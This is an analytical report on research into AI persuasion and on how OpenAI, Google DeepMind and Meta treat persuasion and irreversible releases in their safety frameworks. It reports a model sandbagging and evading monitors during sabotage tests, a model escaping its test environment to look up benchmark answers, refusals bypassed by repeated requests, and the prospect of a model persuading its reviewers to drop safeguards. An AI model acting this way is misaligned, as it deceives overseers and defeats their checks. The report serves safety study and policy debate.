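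Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model combining all the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

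The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real information. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A campaign could therefore mislead many people without intending to.

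Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses an experiment published in Nature in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100. By comparison, political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than ten points. The website Brewminate reports average shifts of ten points in candidate ratings in Canada and Poland. Perhaps Americans had already heard so much about Harris and Trump that a chatbot could add little.

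### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns can already hire professional persuaders, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive than they are. Starting in October 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues held a contest between AI and human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

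The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

Most of the debaters then returned for coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

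The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Listeners were also bad at judging accuracy, since whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

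The contest suited AI in some respects because it took place entirely in text, between strangers, and the humans could not paste in prepared answers. A trusted friend or an experienced negotiator might do better in person. But the experiments ended in May 2026, so they did not include models released since then.

### From opinions to actions

Agreeing with a statement requires no commitment, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave people the chance to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Their two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. People whom AI had tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

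The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. A prompt to give information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Many studies of AI persuasion measure only opinions, so they may miss AI's ability to get sympathisers to act.

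The contest with canvassers also tested behaviour. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p. These are still small actions, and a model that can obtain a signature or a few pence may be unable to persuade anyone to break the law.

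### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

An experiment can show that a model changes people's minds without showing whether it does so fairly. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately for Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered public policies, investments or dietary supplements. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, and others to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. A control group read cards with information that favoured one side.

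In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the two versions usually changed people's minds about equally often. Both were generally more persuasive than the cards on policy and investments. On supplements, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

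Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while vilifying other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a conversation was already going badly.

A company could therefore misjudge how much influence its model has if it only counts manipulative phrases, or miss unfair methods if it only measures changed minds. It would also need to test the model on more than one subject and in more than one country, because results varied across both, especially between India and the other two countries.

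### Persuading other AI systems

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers test persuasion on AI models instead. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had ten recent models try to persuade another model playing a voter. Each model shifted the voter's opinion in the intended direction in at least 82% of conversations. In a separate test of voting, their success rates ranged from 65% to 94%.

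These figures are less alarming than they look. The 82% counts any shift in the intended direction, however small. ByteDance's Doubao model had the lowest success rate in the opinion test and the highest in the voting test, so the two tests do not rank the models consistently. The results also depend on how easily the simulated voter gives in. In an earlier edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), that voter was always OpenAI's o4-mini. Liu and colleagues attribute the high success rates to the models' tendency to comply with whoever they are talking to.

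That habit makes the tests poor evidence about elections but more relevant to oversight. Companies already use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, and a compliant checker might accept a bad excuse. Liu and colleagues trained two models to resist persuasion, which cut the average shift in their opinions by 62% in one and 49% in the other without reducing their general abilities. A good checker must still revise its judgment when the argument is sound, so a company would also want to test for stubbornness.

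### From a conversation to a close vote

The effect of persuasion on an election depends heavily on how many people it reaches. Suppose a million people vote, and a campaign gets 5% of them, or 50,000 people, to have one conversation with its chatbot. Suppose also that support for its candidate rises by 3 points among them, as in the American experiment, and that this means 3 in every 100 switch their votes from the opponent. Then 1,500 people switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points.

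The change in the margin is 2 × reach × shift. The table also shows a shift of 1 point, because only about a third of the effect in the American experiment remained after a month.

| Share of voters reached | Change in margin with a 3-point shift | Change in margin with a 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
| 5% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 30% | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |

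Only the effect in the bottom row would change the result of many elections, and few campaigns could get 30% of voters to debate a chatbot. These figures are probably too high, because people can come to like a candidate slightly more without changing their vote. They also leave out the opposing campaign, which would cancel most of the effect if it reached as many people with an equally good model.

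AI might still make campaigning cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with AI costs $48–$74, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of getting people's attention is included. At those prices, persuading the 1,500 voters in the example would cost $72,000–$111,000 instead of $150,000. That saving is useful, but it would rarely let a campaign do something it couldn't already do.

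### The case against mass persuasion

Sceptics think the experiments make AI look far more persuasive than it would be in ordinary life, mainly because people outside a study can end the conversation whenever they lose interest. The participants were paid to take part, and in the contest with debaters a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it. Holding people's attention may be especially hard for AI, because its most effective method is to present a long stream of facts, which few people would choose to sit through.

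*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news when AI is widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. On this view, AI mostly reinforces existing habits. Even before AI, producing propaganda was not the main difficulty, because there was already far more of it than anyone could read. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes an operation that used AI to publish more articles on more topics. Readers found these articles as persuasive as the operation's earlier work. That is a gain for the propagandists, but the extra articles matter only if they attract more readers.

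Most of the effect also fades. After a month, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

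People may also adapt by learning to dismiss arguments from AI, and websites could require users to prove they are human. So far, the evidence that people will learn to dismiss AI arguments is weak. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive, and participants in the Nature experiments changed their views even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

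The sceptics are probably right about campaigns that must compete for strangers' attention, but their argument is weaker where AI already has people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A developer that gave its chatbot a political slant would already have an audience, and its reach could exceed the 30% in the table. Outsiders could detect a crude slant by asking the chatbot the same questions, but a slant that varied from user to user would be harder to find.

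It is also unclear whether the laboratory results apply to personal agents. The main experiments tested short conversations, but someone might talk every day to an agent that has managed their email for a year, and might trust it much more than an unfamiliar chatbot. If each conversation renewed the effect of the last, the tendency of persuasion to fade would offer little protection. But repetition might add nothing, in which case the agent might be no more dangerous than a single chat. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions still to be studied.

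Short experiments also cannot measure a slow decline in people's agreement about facts. They do show that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. If chatbots are more accurate than the propaganda they displace, the public could end up better informed. But the most persuasive models have low accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that this will happen by itself.

### Persuading a few people

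Some routes to catastrophe do not depend on mass attention. An attacker who targets officials or laboratory staff may need only one of them to give in. Suppose AI contacts 10,000 such people and one in 5,000 does what it asks. The average effect is close to zero, but the attacker has two accomplices. The experiments measured average effects on ordinary opinions, so they provide almost no evidence about such rare responses. Researchers cannot easily test for these responses, because it would be unethical to manipulate people into doing serious harm. However, contacting thousands of people also gives each of them a chance to report the attempt.

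A few thousand committed supporters may be more useful to a group trying to seize power than a small shift in national opinion. The petition experiments suggest that AI is good at getting sympathisers to act, but joining a coup is much more dangerous than signing a petition, and nobody knows whether the same methods would persuade people to do it.

The laboratory results probably apply best to the people who oversee AI systems. Employees who review a model's work are paid to read what it writes, much like participants in an experiment, so inattention doesn't protect them from being persuaded. They may read the model's explanations every day and may find it hard to tell which of its many claims are wrong. But reviewers have expertise that most participants lack, and they can check a claim against the records before acting on it.

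AI lost its advantage in the contest with the debaters when it had to write briefly and slowly, so one possible defence is for a company to limit the length of the arguments a model presents to its reviewers. The company could also have some reviewers judge the records of what the model did without seeing the model's own account. A short explanation can still be false, and the experiments did not test either measure in a safety review.

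## Whether persuasion belongs in a safety framework

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The two companies disagree less about the danger than these decisions suggest.

### The category OpenAI removed

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its main argument was that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort. OpenAI therefore graded models by the best human persuasion they could replace.

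| Level | Persuasive effect | Consequence OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like a newspaper opinion piece, or a talk with an ordinary person | Like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
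| Critical | Could "convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards kept its risk at Medium or below, and could develop it further only if safeguards kept the risk at High or below. A persuasion risk above Medium could therefore have blocked a release on its own.

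The upper levels of the persuasion category were vague, and OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. Models that beat champion debaters in text are probably above Medium, but it is hard to tell whether they are High, because a politician or preacher who changes a country relies on fame, organisation and years of work as well as good arguments. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to decide whether such models are High before releasing its recent ones.

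In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter instead of a core risk.

The 2023 persuasion category included tests for deception and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Both topics are in the 2025 Research Categories, deception under undermining safeguards and social engineering under long-range autonomy. OpenAI dropped the broader question of how well a model can change people's minds.

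OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in its May 2026 governance framework, where it argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand. When OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, it discussed monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention persuasion.

### Google's manipulation threshold

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the new threshold. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reports that, according to a company representative, Google DeepMind had developed new tests for this ability, including studies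 with human participants.

The threshold is still in force. In the current version, from April 2026, Google labels it "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. In the same revision, Google added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation.

Google has a lot of room to decide what the threshold means, because it does not name the high-stakes contexts or specify how large a change in beliefs is substantial. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance organisation, criticises the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This weakness matters more for manipulation than for weapons, because people disagree much more about what counts as harm from manipulation.

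Google also agrees with much of OpenAI's reasoning. It expects harm from manipulation to arrive more slowly than other harms, and it considers "social defenses" viable against large-scale misuse. OpenAI left persuasion for society to address on similar grounds, but Google kept its manipulation threshold and used these points to argue against very costly security. It still recommends the same security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks.

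### Applying the five criteria

OpenAI did not say which of its criteria persuasion fails. It referred to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence where it excluded persuasion, which suggests that persuasion failed the severity criterion, but other readers have drawn a different conclusion.

OpenAI's plausibility criterion requires only an identifiable causal pathway, so persuasion meets it fairly easily. For example, an attacker could talk a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen. Meta's version is harder to meet because its staff must be able to simulate the scenario. They could simulate an attempt to get a password out of a colleague, but not a national election.

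The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and nobody knows whether a model's success at getting people to sign petitions predicts its success at persuading a soldier guarding a weapon. Persuasion tests are also slow. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release, but the best persuasion experiments needed thousands of volunteers. Simulated listeners can't replace those volunteers because they are too easily persuaded. A company could use simulated listeners only to compare each model with the last, and pay for human trials when it saw a large increase in persuasiveness, much as OpenAI follows up automated tests for other risks.

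One per cent of the United States' annual output is roughly $300 billion, so an election that led to disastrous economic policy could reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and a major war could far exceed it. The dispute about severity is over how much of the harm to attribute to the model. If a candidate wins narrowly after a chatbot campaign, the result might also have depended on a televised debate or a rise in fuel prices. But OpenAI's criterion requires only a plausible threat model that leads to severe harm, and the AI model need not be the only cause.

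OpenAI's definition of severe harm is also a poor fit for persuasion. It covers only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a stolen election would qualify only if it later led to one of these. OpenAI's concerns about persuasion in 2023 were largely about democracy.

Whether persuasion is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. Governments have used propaganda to win elections and start wars for centuries, so the outcome itself is old. But the criterion also considers scale, cost and the kind of actor, and OpenAI's 2023 argument about nearly free persuasion fits that wording well. The evidence for ordinary election campaigns is weaker, since the estimated saving per voter is modest once the campaign has paid to get people's attention. The case is stronger for a small group holding long private conversations with thousands of officials, which previously only an organisation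 with a large staff could do. A model that could convince almost anyone would clearly be net new.

Whether persuasion meets the last criterion, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, depends on the route to harm. A gradual loss of trust in public information fails it, because people can respond as the damage builds. A misled voter can change their mind before the next election, and most of the measured effect of a chatbot conversation fades within months. Persuasion that leads to a war could meet the criterion, because the deaths begin at once and the criterion applies only to the harm, however slowly public opinion moved beforehand. Persuasion that leads to a lasting dictatorship could also meet it.

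Measurability thus seems to be the best reason for excluding persuasion from the Tracked Categories, although OpenAI did not single it out.

### A persuader that few people could resist

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, had praised OpenAI for including persuasion in 2023. He argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was wrong to remove it. He accepts that society, or other teams at OpenAI, should handle milder forms of persuasion. But he thinks that no "society-level response" could deal with a model at the old Critical level, and that OpenAI should not pass on responsibility for a High model either.

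He believes the only technical explanation for the exclusion is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He sees the point of that requirement but objects that persuasion could keep people from repairing the harm, because those who should stop the model would "be persuaded not to". A sufficiently persuasive model might convince its testers, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not very persuasive.

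A model's level of persuasive ability matters a great deal. Suppose a dangerous act requires three people to agree, and a model tries to persuade each of them separately.

| Chance of persuading each person | Chance that all three agree |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 8 |
| 90% | About 3 in 4 |

Many of society's defences, including committees, juries and rules that require two signatures, likewise depend on at least one person refusing. They are very effective against a persuader who usually fails but almost useless against one who usually succeeds. The table's figures hold only if the three decisions are independent, but someone who has already agreed might help win over the others.

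OpenAI's reliance on society is therefore reasonable for models that shift average opinion by several points, but not for a model at the old Critical level. The experiments give little reason to expect such a model soon. Larger models have been only modestly more persuasive, and persuading someone to agree with a policy is far easier than getting them to act against their own interests. But the experiments can't rule out much stronger effects from an assistant that someone has trusted for years.

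Mowshowitz's argument also affects when companies should test for persuasion. If models could become persuasive enough to mislead the people who evaluate them, a company needs to detect the ability before it reaches that level, and monitoring after release would be too late. This supports measuring persuasion regularly, even if nobody can yet say where a threshold for halting development should lie.

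### Manipulation by the model itself

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that dropping persuasion "seems right". Its author is not very worried about models changing people's views, which was OpenAI's focus, but is somewhat worried about a model's ability to manipulate and deceive.

It is useful to distinguish a model persuading the public from a model persuading its own developer, because the two dangers call for different responses. When a political group uses a model to campaign, the model may be doing exactly what its user asked, and the harm depends on millions of people outside the company. A model that persuades its developer to drop a safeguard does so without being asked, in a setting the developer fully controls. The developer can choose who reads the model's explanations, require independent checks and restrict what the model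 can do.

OpenAI's 2025 framework only partly addresses this second danger. According to the LessWrong analysis, cyber capabilities are the only Tracked Category that clearly triggers protection against a misaligned model. OpenAI's Astra model triggers that protection because it rates Critical for cybersecurity, but a model that was excellent at misleading people and mediocre at hacking might not.

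OpenAI does test for concealment. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. The results concern hiding from automated monitors, so they provide little evidence about whether Astra could talk an employee into dropping a safeguard.

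A company could test that more directly by giving reviewers work that contains dangerous flaws, letting some of them question the model about it, and comparing how often each group approves the work. If the conversations made reviewers approve more flawed work, the company would know that its checks were weaker than they looked. This test would need far fewer participants than a study of public opinion, and they would be the kind of people whose judgement the company relies on.

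Google's framework classes harmful manipulation as misuse and requires safeguards against it only for external releases. It deals separately with models that might mislead Google's own staff, under misalignment rules that also cover high-risk internal use.

### What a developer could do

If a model reached Google's manipulation threshold, the company would have to build safeguards and test them before release. It would also have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get an internal body to approve it. Google's list of possible safeguards against misuse includes safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, and identity checks.

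Some safeguards would work less well for persuasion than for weapons. A company can train a model to refuse questions about growing pathogens because few people need the answers. But persuasive writing is one of the most common things people ask for, including job applications, sales pitches, charity appeals and political speeches. Models also seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information, so training them to be less persuasive might make them worse at explaining things.

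Limits on scale look more promising, because an influence campaign needs far more conversations or posts than an ordinary user does. A company could require proof of identity from any customer who runs automated political conversations with the public, and make the chatbot disclose who is paying for it. These measures would not stop someone who ran a stolen or openly published copy of the model, so security matters for this threshold too.

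A threshold might also change little in practice. Under Google's framework, a release may be acceptable if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, because it then adds little risk. Researchers have already made a small, freely available model roughly as persuasive as a much larger one. If many such models reached the threshold, Google could argue that restricting its own would barely reduce the risk.

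OpenAI addresses persuasion through measures outside its safety framework. It bans using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits manipulating political views. Its investigators look for influence operations, shut them down and report their findings. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that promotes records of where digital content came from, and has supported Florida and California bills on the subject.

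Unlike laboratory tests, investigations show what real propagandists do with a model. But they begin only after release, miss operations that nobody detects, and work only where OpenAI can see how people use its models. Records of origin help people spot fake photographs, but labelling an argument as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive.

None of these measures sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to delay a model. A threshold in the framework would add that commitment and a duty to test models before release. The usage rules would remain the main protection against everyday abuse.

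### Who decides which persuasion is legitimate

A public health campaign and a disinformation campaign can both change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in a high-stakes setting. A company that wants to restrict one and allow the other has to decide which is which. This may be easy when one side spreads dangerous lies about a vaccine, but it is much harder in an election, where each side may sincerely believe that the other's victory would be a disaster.

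One solution is to judge the methods of persuasion and ignore the conclusion. A company could forbid fake identities, invented evidence and threats, whichever side uses them. People with opposing politics could accept such a rule, and it matches the usual distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. But it would not stop harmful persuasion that relied on carefully selected facts.

OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is neutral between parties, but it applies to honest campaigns as well as dishonest ones. It may also favour groups that can afford large staffs over small groups that would benefit most from cheap AI help.

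AI companies also have their own interests. They lobby governments on AI regulation, and a company that decided what political persuasion its model could help with would also be deciding how well its critics could argue against it. Governments are not obviously better judges, since those in power have an even greater interest in restricting their opponents' persuasion. Outside auditors could at least check whether a model helps both sides of a dispute equally well.

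This problem is a good reason to limit what a framework restricts, but not to avoid testing. A company can measure how persuasive a model is by asking it to argue both sides of many questions, without deciding which side is right. The difficult judgements come when the company chooses safeguards. It could publish the measurements and leave many of those choices to legislatures and electoral authorities, which would then have evidence to use in developing the societal solutions OpenAI has called for.

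### Why OpenAI kept automated research

OpenAI argued for tracking self-improvement because the risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. That argument would apply equally well to a very persuasive model. In both cases the final harm is hard to predict, and the available tests measure a capability but not how often it would lead to catastrophe.

OpenAI tracks biological and cyber risks even though it evidently thinks society must help address them, so the need for action by society does not explain why it treats persuasion differently. In its framework, OpenAI promises to respond to a model with Critical biological capability partly by contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and it makes a similar promise about cyberdefence.

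A better explanation is that OpenAI has much more control over automated research, which happens inside the company, than over public persuasion. The outcome of public persuasion depends largely on voters, journalists and rival campaigns, and the company's main options for limiting it are the usage rules it already has. Automated research could also advance faster than OpenAI's safeguards against every other risk, whereas public persuasion has no comparable effect on those safeguards.

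These are principled reasons for treating automated research and persuasion differently, but they aren't among the five criteria. They also don't apply to a model that persuades the people who oversee it. Such a model would threaten all the company's safeguards from within, as automated research does. OpenAI's Research Category on undermining safeguards covers part of this danger but has no threshold.

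OpenAI's reasons also do not justify dropping persuasion from the framework's categories altogether. Persuasion seems to fit the Research Categories, which include capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously. Mowshowitz had OpenAI's o3 model assess the company's argument, and the response included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a Research Category. A chatbot's output is weak evidence, but this recommendation follows from OpenAI's own definitions. That change would have committed the company to further study without blocking any release. OpenAI says it still studies its models' persuasive abilities, but the 2025 framework does not explain why persuasion is not a Research Category.

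## Irreversible releases and acting on theoretical risks

A company that leaves a danger out of its safety framework can often correct the mistake later by adding safeguards to a model or withdrawing it. It loses that chance once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Supporters of a wider scope argue that companies should therefore consider some dangers before anyone has observed them.

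### Why an open-weight release is permanent

People who use a hosted model send their requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor the requests, block dangerous answers, close accounts or withdraw the model. People who download an open-weight model run it on their own computers, where the developer can do none of this. They can also copy the model and pass it on.

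A downloaded model may still refuse dangerous requests if the developer trained it to, but this protection is weak. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in mid-2026. One of them, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

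Safeguards on hosted models fail too, but someone can then intervene. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model and the underlying Mythos model after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, exposing Mythos's hacking abilities. Those controls would have achieved little if people around the world had already downloaded the weights.

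### What later users can get out of a model

A company usually has weeks or months to test a model, but a published copy stays available for years. During that time, users can train it further, connect it to better tools or spend more computing power on each task. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance.

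OpenAI tried to allow for this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They first rewarded it for complying with every request, which removed its refusals without reducing its abilities. They then trained it on hacking contests and, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats. The retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High threshold in both fields. The retrained model may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI gives these results as one of its reasons for releasing the models.

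The researchers did not run the same exercise for self-improvement. They judged that gpt-oss was far from High and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. That judgement was reasonable for a 2025 model but would be harder to defend for a model that can already complete many research tasks without help.

Further training can make a released model much more capable. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training its earlier open-weight model, K3, much further, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without special precautions solved 90.5%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Anyone else with K3's weights could in principle have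 made the same improvement, although few attackers have Moonshot's skill and computing power. Tests of K3 as released were therefore a poor guide to how capable it could become with further training.

Before Meta publishes a model's weights, it now trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate an upper bound on its abilities, and it assumes that attackers can do the same. But the bound covers only the training methods Meta knows about at the time, and the weights will still be available when someone finds a better method.

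### Other steps that are hard to undo

Theft also puts a model beyond its developer's control. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so a theft may create one uncontrolled copy instead of thousands. But the developer doesn't choose when the theft happens and may not know that it has.

Nobody can withdraw a published method either. Hackenburg and colleagues described how to make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one, and anyone can now apply their technique to other open-weight models. Publication helps people prepare defences, but it can also make models more dangerous long after their developers tested them.

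Even with a hosted model, competitors can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Fortune reports that Anthropic has accused five Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this illicitly. Withdrawing the original model would not affect the models already trained on its answers.

A self-sustaining research loop is less clearly irreversible. A company that used AI to build better AI could still switch off its own computers. But if several companies were running such loops, none could end the process alone. A company might also find it hard to stop if its staff no longer understood the research well enough to continue it themselves.

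### Meta's argument about theoretical risks

In its 2025 framework, Meta defended a narrow scope. It wanted to concentrate on the outcomes it considered most urgent, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, instead of spreading its efforts across theoretical risks from capabilities "that may not plausibly be presented by the technology we are actually building". It also warned that inferring danger from a capability alone could hold back useful models that pose no catastrophic risk.

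Meta's argument is partly a sensible point about resources, since a team that tests for many speculative dangers has less time for the ones it understands best. But people call risks theoretical for different reasons, and the argument is much stronger for some of these risks than for others.

Some risks are theoretical only because nobody has observed the harm. No novice is known to have caused a pandemic with AI help, yet researchers can describe each step and test many of them. Meta stressed that the catastrophes in its own framework did not reflect its models' capabilities, so it cannot have meant to exclude all such risks. Waiting to observe a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of a safety framework. Sometimes a milder event provides a warning. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

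For other risks, such as those from automated AI research, researchers can explain how the harm could happen but can't reliably estimate its probability. This makes it hard to decide how much to spend on reducing them, but it isn't evidence that they are small.

Meta's argument is most convincing when nobody can describe a mechanism. If someone fears that chatbots will somehow cause society to collapse, a company has nothing to test and no way to choose a safeguard. The fear might become a reason to act if someone worked out the steps. One such step, a model persuading an employee to drop a safeguard, is already specific enough to test.

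Meta removed the passage about theoretical risks from its 2026 framework and instead promises "systematic evaluation of emergent, less substantiated risks" alongside work on the highest priorities. Its definition of a Critical model also mentions new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot characterise or bound. Meta still requires a causal pathway, but it now treats some uncertainty about a risk as a reason for caution.

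### The value of waiting

Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversibility can justify acting before the evidence is complete. Their examples were environmental. A government that floods a valley to build a dam cannot restore the valley later, but if it waits, it can still build the dam and may meanwhile learn how much people value the valley.

Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn will be too quick to take an irreversible step. The OECD credits Arrow, Fisher and Henry with the concept of quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The concept applies only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.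 It applies even to someone who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average result.

For example, suppose that releasing an AI model produces benefits worth 10 in each of two periods (the numbers here are invented). There is a 2% chance that the model has a hidden hazard, which would cause a loss of 1,000 if the company published the weights. After one period, the company will know whether the hazard exists.

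If the company publishes the weights now, it gains 20 in benefits and faces an expected loss of 20 (2% × 1,000). If it waits, it gives up the first period's benefits and publishes only if the model turns out to be safe. It could also host the model during the first period and withdraw it if the hazard appears. Suppose this limits the loss to 100.

| Choice | Benefits in first period | Expected benefits in second period | Expected loss | Total |
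|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish if safe | 0 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Host now, then continue if safe | 10 | 9.8 | 2 | 17.8 |

For a hazard that would cause a loss of L, publishing now is worth 20 − 0.02L and waiting is worth 9.8, so waiting is better when L is more than 510.

If the loss is between 510 and 1,000, the company should wait even though publishing would do more good than harm on average. At a loss of 800, for example, publishing is worth 20 − 16, or 4, while waiting is worth 9.8. A company that only checked whether the benefits exceeded the expected harm would publish anyway.

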